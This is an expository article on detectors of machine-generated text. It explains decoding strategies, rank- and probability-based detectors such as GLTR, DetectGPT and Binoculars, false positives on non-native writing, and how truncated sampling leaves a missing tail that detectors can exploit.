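# Shallow statistical cues learned by detectors of machine-generated text

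## How machine text is generated and how detectors are trained

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that scores a passage as human-written or machine-generated. Universities run detectors on student work, and publishers and archives want them for similar reasons. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) note in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that entrants in public competitions have built systems with more than 97% accuracy. Yet language models improved steadily over the same years, which should have made detection harder. Detectors succeed partly because they often rely on features that have little to do with what a passage means, such as how predictable each word is, which words never occur, how often common words appear, or where the lines break.

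Shallow cues in detectors can also affect how text generators are trained. Researchers have tried adversarial training, which uses the score of a detector (called a discriminator in this role) as the generator's reward. If the score depends on a superficial regularity, the generator can earn reward by reproducing that regularity, whether or not the writing improves.

### From probabilities to text

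Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early detection research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A rule then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call the picking step decoding. The rule is called the decoder, or decoding strategy. Because the decoder is separate from the model, one model can produce text with quite different statistics under different decoders.

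For example, suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The first column below lists the probability the model gives each one.

| Token | Untruncated | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.556 | 0.515 |
| mug | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| pot | 0.150 | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
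| sink | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.072 |
| hat | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so "hat" is drawn with probability 0.03. Temperature sampling divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Setting T = 0.5 squares every probability, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.03 becomes 0.0009. After dividing by the new total of 0.3408, "cup" has a probability of 0.734 and "hat" about 0.0026. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. A T above 1 flattens the distribution.

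Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 3, the probabilities of "cup", "mug" and "pot" total 0.90, so each is divided by 0.90, and the probabilities of the other two tokens are set to zero. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, the first three tokens are not enough, but adding "sink" brings the total to 0.97, so only "hat" is removed.

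The zeros are the important entries for detection. Low temperature makes "hat" rare, but a long enough text would still contain it. Under either form of truncation, "hat" cannot appear in this position, however much text the system writes. The softmax by itself never produces an exact zero, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out, so any word remains possible under untruncated sampling.

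Top-k and nucleus sampling differ most when the shape of the probability distribution changes. If the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to one token, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 3 also keeps two improbable ones. When hundreds of continuations are about equally reasonable, a small k excludes most of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* and said its main advantage was that the number of permitted tokens varies with the context, typically between one and a thousand.

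Developers truncate because of the tail, the many tokens that are each improbable in a given context but together hold appreciable probability. The tail contains tens of thousands of tokens, and untruncated sampling will draw from it repeatedly over a few paragraphs. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 text produced this way drifted into incoherence. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could really occur in that context. However, the same threshold necessarily discards some other tokens that could also occur, and human writers still use those tokens.

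Some systems also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token already in the text. *CTRL* (2019) introduced it to prevent repetition in near-greedy decoding. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent chat models mostly don't use it.

### Three kinds of detector

In 2019, as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues sorted automatic detectors into three families in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) use nearly the same division.

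The simplest detectors are small classifiers that use counts of features a person has chosen. The classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each count. Solaiman and colleagues counted single words and pairs of adjacent words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used 27 features that ignore which words appear, including sentence length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation marks and line breaks.

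Another approach is called zero-shot because it needs no training as a detector. It uses an existing language model to compute the probability of each token in the passage, then compares a summary of those probabilities with a threshold. The simplest summary is the probability of the whole passage. GLTR, a tool from 2019, instead uses each token's rank in the model's list of possible next tokens. Current methods are more elaborate. Binoculars, for instance, compares a passage's perplexity (a measure of how improbable its tokens are under a language model) with a second figure computed from the predictions of two models.

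Finally, developers can fine-tune a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already been trained on large amounts of text, by training it further on passages labelled human or machine. The network forms its own features, which makes the detector stronger but harder to inspect. In tests by Solaiman and colleagues, a fine-tuned RoBERTa identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Voznyuk and Grabovoy describe fine-tuned models as the state of the art, though they need a lot of labelled text.

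*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) compares all three families of detector on the same task. The passages were 192 tokens long, half of them web text and half written by GPT-2. When GPT-2's text was generated with top-k sampling (k = 40), fine-tuned BERT was right 88% of the time, a classifier based on word counts 79%, and a threshold on total probability 61%. Word counts, which ignore word order, were therefore enough to achieve most of BERT's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. With untruncated sampling, the word-count classifier's accuracy fell to 59% and BERT's to 79%, so BERT was using more than word frequencies.

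### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of passages a detector labels correctly. With equal numbers of human and machine passages, random guessing gives 50%. Most detectors output a score, so accuracy also depends on the cut-off chosen for labeling a passage as machine-generated.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, measures a detector's performance without a cut-off. It is the chance that a random machine passage scores as more machine-like than a random human one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be inaccurate at the cut-off in use. Suppose two machine passages score 0.45 and 0.40, and two human passages score 0.30 and 0.10. Every machine passage outranks every human passage, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But with the cut-off at 0.5, the detector labels all four as human and its accuracy is 50%. The BERT detector of Ippolito and colleagues was a milder case. On the top-k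 passages, its AUROC was 0.99 but its accuracy was only 88%, and it mistook machine text for human more often than the reverse.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) reports detectors whose AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.01 when only the decoding settings changed. At 0.01, a detector still separates the two classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

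Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the machine class and one for the human class. For the machine class, precision P is the share of passages labelled "machine" that are machine-generated, and recall R is the share of machine-generated passages that are labelled "machine". F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. The F1 for the human class is calculated the same way. On a balanced test set, a detector that labels every passage "machine" has P = 0.5 and R = 1 for the machine class, so its F1 for that class is 0.667. Its F1 for the human class is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.333. That value in a results table usually means the detector gives every passage the same label.

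### Why training finds shallow cues

All three measures describe how well a detector separates the labels in one collection of texts. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that a high benchmark score does not establish that the detector measures authorship rather than topic, genre, length or how the data were collected. The reason is how detectors are trained, which even the simplest classifier can illustrate.

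Logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set out in the classification chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Any property of the input can be a feature. Training starts with the weights at zero and goes through the labelled examples, correcting each weight as follows:

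new weight = old weight − step size × (predicted probability − true label) × feature value

Suppose the label is 1 for machine and 0 for human, and one feature is 1 if the passage contains a line break and 0 otherwise. The first example is a human passage with a line break. All weights start at zero, so the predicted probability of "machine" is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the line-break weight moves from 0 to −0.05. The next example is a machine passage without line breaks, so its feature value is 0 and the line-break weight doesn't change. After thousands of such pairs, the weight is strongly negative, and a line break counts as evidence of human authorship. If the machine passages had contained line breaks as often as the human ones, their corrections would have pushed the weight back up, keeping it near zero.

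The formula does not account for why a feature and a label occur together. A difference in reasoning and a difference in file conversion lead to the same correction if they separate the classes equally well, and a feature that is easy to compute and almost always right will dominate. Fine-tuning a large network adjusts far more weights, but it also favors any feature that reduces the error on the training examples.

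A shallow cue is a feature that separates human and machine text in the data at hand and can be computed without understanding the text. Shallow cues can be real differences between the two kinds of writing. Their reliability depends on where they come from, and they have three main origins.

The decoder affects how easily machine text can be detected. Solaiman and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on text from the largest GPT-2 model and reached 74% accuracy when the text was generated with untruncated sampling. The same kind of classifier reached 93% when the text was generated with top-k sampling at k = 40. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 19 points came from the decoder.

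Cues can also come from the model's training. A modern chat model is pretrained on huge text collections, then instruction-tuned on example responses, then trained to favour the kinds of responses people preferred. Any of these stages can leave it with characteristic vocabulary and phrasing. In two collections of scientific abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that formatting did almost nothing to distinguish human from machine text, while word choice separated them nearly perfectly, largely because average word length differed. They treat this as a true stylistic difference, but they did not vary the decoder, so sampling may account for some of it.

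Cues can also come from how a dataset is assembled rather than from the language model. In the arXiv collections that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, the human abstracts kept the line wrapping and other whitespace of their source files, while the machine abstracts were unwrapped. In one collection, 99% of the abstracts could be labeled correctly just by checking for a double space. The term "artifacts" here refers to cues left by the decoder or by dataset assembly, not to a model's stylistic habits, which are also shallow cues.

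A detector's score on one benchmark is not enough to distinguish these origins. Researchers usually check for transfer by testing the detector on text from a decoder, model or source that was absent from its training data. Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features and reached an F1 of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but performance dropped sharply when the domain or the generating model changed. The most influential features also differed markedly between the two benchmarks. One benchmark drew its human texts largely from fiction and the other from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv, so the "human" label covered different kinds of prose.

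## Token rank and probability as cues

Most decoders favour tokens that a language model ranks as most likely to come next, so a passage with few lower-ranked tokens looks machine-generated. GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) made this check publicly available in 2019, and many later detectors refine the same measurement.

### GLTR's three tests

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) assumed in *GLTR* that systems produce natural-looking text by sampling mostly from the head of the distribution. Their tool does not need access to the model that wrote the passage. The public version scored text with a small GPT-2 or with BERT, because they hypothesised that the method would also work for other large language models whose decoders favoured the head.

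The tool computes three quantities at each position. In the earlier example, a model continued "She poured the tea into the" with "cup" (probability 0.50), "mug" (0.25), "pot" (0.15), "sink" (0.07) or "hat" (0.03). Suppose the author wrote "sink". The probability test gives 0.07. The rank test gives 4, because three tokens were more probable. The entropy test ignores the chosen word and measures how uncertain the model was beforehand:

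H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Here H is 1.27. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.61 if all five were equally likely. Entropy is low when the model assigns most of the probability to a few tokens. Gehrmann and colleagues expected human authors to pick unlikely words even where entropy is low, and decoders to avoid such words there.

The tool's main display colours each word by its rank. Words in the model's top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red, and the rest purple. A GPT-2 story about unicorns in the Andes was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple.

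Gehrmann and colleagues used the distribution of each document's words over the same four bands as input to a logistic regression classifier. They tested it on 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine sources were GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, GPT-2 with top-k sampling at k = 40, and Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting local sports results and governors' races. The human sources were children's books, New York Times articles, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. In each round, they trained the classifier on two human and two machine sources and tested it on the remaining pair.

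The rank bands reached an average AUC of 0.87 with GPT-2 as the scoring model and 0.85 with BERT. A bag-of-words classifier reached only 0.63. The average probability GPT-2 gave to the words reached 0.71, but its results varied widely from one pair of sources to another. Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.41 times as often as machine texts did, and the fitted classifier treated such words as strong evidence of human authorship.

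Testing on unseen sources makes this a stricter trial than most. But it used only 300 documents, and both sets of GPT-2 text came from decoders that favor the most probable tokens. None came from untruncated sampling, where the tool's assumption does not hold.

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether the colours help people. Thirty-five students from a university course on language processing judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, with a limit of 90 seconds. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Without the colours, the students did worse than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "machine", since three of every five texts were machine-generated. Practice and instruction may account for some of the improvement, because every student saw the plain texts first and received a short tutorial in between.

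### A replication close to chance

Ippolito and colleagues tested four rank bands as a detection cue on a much larger collection, with about 250,000 machine-written training passages for each decoding method. The AUC was 0.52 for top-k text, 0.56 for nucleus sampling and 0.55 for untruncated sampling, only slightly better than guessing. The same GPT-2 model had written and scored the machine text, which should have made the task easier.

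They attribute the gap to the human texts. Their own texts came from the same distribution as GPT-2's training data, while GLTR's came from children's books, newspapers and scientific journals. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so other kinds of writing, such as novels or abstracts, may contain more words that it ranks low. If so, part of GLTR's score of 0.87 came from differences in genre rather than authorship.

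The GLTR paper sets the limits of its rank bands at 10, 100 and 1,000, and Chen and Liu (2023) give the same limits in *STADEE*. Ippolito and colleagues describe GLTR's bands as rank 1, ranks 2 to 5, ranks 6 to 100, and everything beyond, so their replication used a different division. Both versions separate words inside the top 100 from words outside it.

The AUC of 0.52 for top-k text is surprisingly low. With k = 40, a generator never picks a token ranked below 40th, so the last band should be empty for machine text but not for human text. The choice of human text probably cannot explain the low AUC alone. A mismatch in how the passages were split into tokens or given context might have blurred the ranks. When Ippolito and colleagues used 50 bands of 1,000 ranks each, the AUC for top-k text rose to 0.76, but the AUCs for the other two decoders stayed at 0.56 and 0.55.

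Rank bands were more useful in Chen and Liu's tests on Chinese text from ChatGPT. Their detector, which gives a small neural network the probability, rank and entropy at every position in order, achieved an F1 score only 9.28% higher than GLTR's. The bands therefore carry information, but the figure of 0.87 comes from one small collection and is a poor guide to how well they work elsewhere.

### Comparing probability with a baseline

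Detectors that put a threshold on likelihood, the probability of the whole passage, can err because some subjects are harder to predict than others, whoever writes about them. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector is given the answer without the request, and "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. The passage therefore had a higher perplexity than typical human writing, and a likelihood threshold would have labelled it human.

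More recent detectors try to correct for this by comparing the passage's probability with a baseline, the probability expected for that kind of text. They differ in where they get the baseline.

**DetectGPT.** Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, use slightly altered copies of the passage. A second model, T5, replaces random two-word spans covering about 15% of the words, and the procedure produces 100 such copies. The score is

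d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

where x is the original passage, x′ stands for the altered copies, and p is the probability under the model suspected of writing it. The detector then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities. If log probability is the height of a landscape, machine text tends to sit near a local peak, where almost any small change leads downhill. Human text more often sits on a slope, where a change may lead up or down. This is why Mitchell and colleagues describe the score as a measure of curvature.

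On news articles, DetectGPT's average AUROC across five generators was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for likelihood and 0.87 for average log rank. On short stories, DetectGPT again reached 0.97, but likelihood alone reached 0.95. Comparing a passage with altered copies of itself therefore helped most where raw probability did badly. This comparison also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to score every copy.

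**Fast-DetectGPT.** Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of that cost. They leave the passage as it is and consider which other tokens the model could have chosen at each position. The score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log probability to expect if every token were a random draw from the model's predictions, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. In the tea example, μ is −1.27 and σ is 0.72. The word "cup", with a log probability of −0.69, scores about 0.8, while "sink", at −2.66, scores about −1.9. For a whole passage, the log probabilities, expected values and variances each add up over the positions.

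The value of μ is the entropy with its sign reversed, so the numerator adds two of GLTR's measurements. On text from five open models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50 and likelihood alone 0.87, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.99. It was also about 340 times faster than DetectGPT. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Bao and colleagues had to score with other models, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.93 and DetectGPT 0.72.

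Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts around 0. However, text drawn from the scoring model by untruncated sampling would also average about 0, because each token would be a random draw from the same predictions. A typical score of 3 implies that the generator either chose probable tokens more often than its own probabilities imply or differed from the scoring model. Even with the correction, the method depends partly on the decoder.

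**Binoculars.** Hans and colleagues take their baseline from a second language model. One model, the observer, scores the passage. The other, the performer, predicts what might have come next at each position. The Binoculars score B is a ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log O(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w) log O(w)

L is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the actual token at position i, and w runs over the vocabulary. O and P are the probabilities that the observer and the performer assign at that position, given the text so far. PPL is perplexity, so the numerator is the observer's average surprise at the words in the passage. X-PPL, or cross-perplexity, replaces those words with the performer's predictions. The denominator is therefore the average surprise to expect from a machine continuing the same text. (This follows the verbal description by Hans and colleagues, whose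 printed formula for the denominator has the two models the other way round.)

An unusual subject tends to raise both quantities, and the ratio stays low if the passage is no more surprising than a machine's continuation would be. The capybara passage scored 0.73. Binoculars labels a text as machine-generated if it scores below 0.901, and human texts average about 1. With two versions of the Falcon model as observer and performer, the method detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

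That result holds for ordinary text from the decoders in the test, but Dubois and colleagues found that probability-based detectors can fail badly when the decoder changes. These detectors can also mistake famous documents for machine text, because a model assigns high probability to text it has memorised. The United States Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold.

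### Newer models and the least probable tokens

Chat training seems to make a language model's text more predictable and less like human text. Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues (2024), in *To Burst or Not to Burst*, generated text with LLaMA 13B and with Vicuna 13B, the same model trained further for chat, using the same set of decoders for both. They measured the separation between the scores of human and machine texts on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For average log probability, the separation was 0.47 with LLaMA and 0.86 with Vicuna. Some of the predictability that detectors pick up therefore comes from a model's training rather than its decoder.

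Detectors that use likelihood alone do poorly on text from some recent models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal. People and machines both use stock phrases such as "we propose an efficient framework", which are highly probable whoever writes them. Human and machine text differ mainly where the word choice is unexpected.

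To check this, they generated news text with Llama 3 8B and scored it with GPT-J. Human and machine texts differed in average log rank by 1.59 among the 15% of tokens with the lowest probability in each passage, and by 0.45 among high-probability tokens. Their detector, Uncertainty, averages the log probabilities of those lowest-probability tokens and adds a measure of entropy at the same positions. A second version, Uncertainty++, also compares the log probabilities with random draws, as Fast-DetectGPT does.

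The table gives AUROCs for scientific text, again with GPT-J as the scoring model. In the last column, GPT-5 had paraphrased its own output.

| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Uncertainty | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty++ | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Probability still separates human text from the output of these models if the detector scores the right tokens. In a separate test on text from an older model, GPT-Neo, scoring only the least probable tokens raised the AUROC of plain likelihood by about 0.25.

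The advantage is not universal. On Reddit posts, the restriction lowered Uncertainty++'s score from 0.95 to 0.89 when the generator was GPT-4 Turbo, and lowered it slightly for Llama 3 8B. On financial text from GPT-5, no method that Guo and colleagues tried reached 0.80. Each of their collections held only 150 human texts, so small differences between detectors mean little, but the drop after paraphrasing is too large to dismiss.

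### Plain and non-native prose

A detector that counts predictable wording as evidence of machine authorship may also flag people who write predictably. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.22% for the TOEFL essays and 5.19% for the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

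The TOEFL and American groups differed in more than first language, such as in age and the task they were given, so a further experiment changed the wording of the same essays. When ChatGPT revised the TOEFL essays towards a native speaker's vocabulary, their false positive rate fell to 11.77%, even though the revision added machine-written wording. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.65%. This is good evidence that limited vocabulary caused the errors, at least in these detectors, most of which relied on GPT-2.

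The size of the problem in other detectors is disputed. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners, and it correctly labelled 99.67% of them as human. Correcting the essays' grammar did not change that figure.

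In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) reported a much lower accuracy for Binoculars, 68.34%, on essays by German and Spanish learners of English. Fast-DetectGPT scored 71.71%. They configured both detectors on a mixture of learner essays and machine text, instead of keeping the published threshold for Binoculars, and compared them with their own detector. The difference between 99.67% and 68.34% may be due as much to the threshold as to the essays.

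The language of the text also matters. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used a small Llama model to measure the average surprise per token in Czech essays. Essays by non-native speakers averaged 3.48 and those by native schoolchildren 3.19, so the non-native essays were less predictable. The researchers suggest that a limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict while spelling and grammar mistakes make it harder, and that the mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because it has many word endings to get wrong. None of the three kinds of detector they tried was consistently biased against non-native writers of Czech.

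They also ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much lower than 61%, but the gap between the groups is still substantial. Using their Llama model, they confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable, but Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with predictability. Some other feature of the essays must have led to the errors, and they did not identify it.

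In the largest test so far, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared manuscripts by non-native authors before and after professional editing. *Style as a Confound* uses manuscripts from an editing company where one of the three researchers works. More than 100,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence on them. Among the unedited manuscripts from those years, Binoculars flagged 0.0%, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and GLTR and plain likelihood flagged nearly all. The near-100% rates probably reflect the choice of cut-off more than the methods themselves, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same cut-off of 0.5.

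Comparing the two versions of each manuscript avoids much of this difficulty, because the cut-off stays the same. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. This fits the Czech finding, since removing mistakes should make prose more predictable. However, Park and colleagues caution that their analysis does not establish which changes caused the shift. The false positive rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on labelled examples, fell from 16.7% to 7.6% on the same documents.

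## The missing tail left by truncated sampling

Human writers sometimes use tokens that truncation rules out, so a long passage without any of them suggests that a machine wrote it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) gives this as one reason detectors recognise articles by Grover, a language model built to study machine-written disinformation. The paper also found that text sampled without truncation moves further from human writing as it gets longer, so removing truncation does not prevent detection.

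### Drift in untruncated text

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2, and its largest version also has 1.5 billion parameters. Zellers and colleagues trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. It writes the body of an article from a headline, date, author and website. Readers found its rewritten propaganda more trustworthy than the originals.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" used the largest Grover model to measure perplexity at each position in human-written articles and in articles the model generated. The articles sampled without truncation had higher perplexity than the human ones, and the gap widened with position. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, perplexity was lower and rose less.

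They attribute the drift to exposure bias, a mismatch between a language model's training and its generation. In training, the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, but in generation it must also continue from its own output. It was not trained to continue from its own mistakes, so one strange word may make the next prediction worse. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early remedy, which replaces some of the human words with the model's predictions during training.

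In text sampled without truncation, tokens from the least likely 4% of the probability mass appear about once every 25 tokens, or 41 times in 1,024. Holtzman and colleagues blame these tokens directly, arguing that the tail as a whole has too much probability. If so, the text would look odd even if its own mistakes never made the model's later predictions worse. Truncation removes the improbable tokens in either case, so the improvement at p = 0.96 does not show which explanation is right.

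Researchers also disagree about whether errors accumulate. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both human-written openings and openings it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the human openings should have led to much better continuations. The researchers divided the quality score after human openings by the score after the model's own, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. With BLEU, a measure of overlap with human text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words. Even when they shuffled the words of the human openings, the model recovered and wrote fairly good text. They concluded that exposure bias does limited harm, which does not seem to grow.

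*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2 was much less certain about the next word in its own long generations than in human text. Expressed as a number of plausible choices, its uncertainty was 23.7 for human text and 61.2 for its generations. Uncertainty also rose in the three other models tested, though in one only from 28.1 to 34.7. The paper proves that a model with a very small average error per word can still, in the worst case, produce long texts whose statistics are far from those of human language.

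*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) also found that errors accumulate with length. Perplexity on human text was a poor measure of this accumulation (correlation 0.40) because it averages the error at each step and doesn't account for how one error leads to another.

Text length may partly explain the conflict. The openings that He and colleagues scored were at most 60 words long, while Grover's articles ran to 1,024 tokens, so their test could have missed a slow drift. The problem also appears in newer models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied a small Qwen3 model trained on the step-by-step reasoning of larger models. The small model predicted differently after its own text than after a larger model's text, and the paper concludes that errors accumulate rapidly once the small model generates alone. Overall, there is good evidence that untruncated text drifts, but less agreement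 on how much of the drift comes from exposure bias.

### The chance of staying inside the nucleus

Suppose a generator uses nucleus sampling with threshold p. Every token it writes lies inside the nucleus, by construction. A human author is under no such restriction. If the model's probabilities match what people write, the author's next token falls inside the nucleus with probability p. The chance that two tokens in a row do so is p × p, and for a text of n tokens it is

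P(all n tokens inside the nucleus) = pⁿ

At p = 0.96, this probability is about 50% for 17 tokens and 1.7% for 100 tokens. For 1,024 tokens, the longest texts in the Grover experiments, it is about 7 in 10¹⁹.

By the same numbers, if a detector had access to the exact nucleus at each position, every token inside it would multiply the odds of machine authorship by 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A hundred such tokens would multiply the odds by 59. A single token outside the nucleus would prove that the passage was not the unedited output of that generator and decoder.

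The formula assumes that the nucleus holds exactly p, that the model is calibrated, and that positions are independent. The nucleus usually holds more than p (0.97 for p = 0.95 in the tea example), so human tokens should fall outside it less often than the formula implies.

A model is calibrated if tokens given a total probability of 0.9 include the next word 90% of the time. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested this for OPT, a family of open models, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The models were overconfident, so a nucleus with p = 0.9 contained the actual next word less than 90% of the time. The error was largest where the models were most certain, and it grew moderately with model size. With an overconfident model, the formula is too conservative because human authors choose words outside the nucleus more often than it predicts.

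The independence assumption also fails. A rare surname is hard to predict at its first mention and much easier at its second. A technical article may contain many improbable terms, while a routine announcement contains almost none. The number of tokens outside the nucleus will therefore vary more between texts than the formula suggests, and some formulaic human texts may have none.

A weaker version of the argument needs none of these assumptions. Suppose a text has at least m positions where the author's chance of choosing a token outside the nucleus is at least ε, whatever came before. Then

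P(all tokens inside the nucleus) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵐ

The bound still shrinks exponentially as m grows, but much more slowly when ε is small. If ε is 1% at half the positions, the bound is 0.6% for a 1,024-token text and 61% for a 100-token text, which would be weak evidence. The missing tail should therefore make long texts from a truncating decoder detectable, but the exact figures from pⁿ are not very reliable.

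A detector would need the generator's own probabilities, the prompt and the value of p to locate the nucleus exactly. It usually has none of these, a difficulty the formula leaves out. A detector that uses a different model from the generator's may place the edge of the nucleus somewhere else.

### Grover as a detector of its own text

Zellers and colleagues argue that this is why Grover was the best detector of Grover. They turned the model into a detector by adding a layer that outputs "human" or "machine", then fine-tuned it on 5,000 articles of each kind. To limit the overlap between generator and detector, they started the detector from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps, while the generator was trained for 800,000. The two models still assigned high probability to nearly the same words.

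Grover detected its own articles with about 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. These included BERT, GPT-2, and FastText, which counts words and short phrases. Each result is for the decoder setting that made detection hardest in validation for that pair of generator and detector.

Accuracy also depended on the relative sizes of the generator and detector. When both were versions of Grover and the same size, accuracy was roughly 90%. It fell below 81% when the generator was larger and rose above 98% when the detector was larger. With only 16 to 256 example articles from the largest generator, Grover's accuracy as a detector was about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover, generated with a range of thresholds, raised it to around 78%.

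Detection was hardest when p was roughly between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector. At higher values, the generator draws from the tail more often and drifts. Lower values truncate more of the tail, so human writers would more often choose a word that the generator cannot.

The value of p that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for the Grover detector of the same size. Cutting off more of the tail did not seem to give BERT much extra information. Zellers and colleagues think this supports their view that Grover does best because it can detect where the tail begins, and so whether a decoder removed it.

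The Grover detector may have done better simply because it had trained on far more news. Architecture alone does not explain its advantage, since the GPT-2 detectors shared that architecture and still did worse. BERT, for example, received only 50,000 further training steps on news articles, against the Grover detector's 700,000. A model trained on more news should be better at recognising ordinary human news, whether or not the generated text has a missing tail.

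In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 text, Solaiman and colleagues found that fine-tuned RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than a fine-tuned GPT-2 detector of equal size, a result they describe as partly contrary to Grover's. RoBERTa was more accurate even though it had no direct access to the point where GPT-2's tail was cut, since it doesn't generate text in the ordinary way and divides words into tokens differently from GPT-2.

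Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa benefits from using the words on both sides of each position, while GPT-2 uses only those to the left. That cannot be the whole reason, because BERT also uses both sides and did worse than Grover. The two experiments also differed in their generators, training texts and decoder settings. Together they suggest that sharing the generator's probabilities can help a detector, but that a strong model can learn enough from labelled examples without them.

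### How often human writers use the missing tokens

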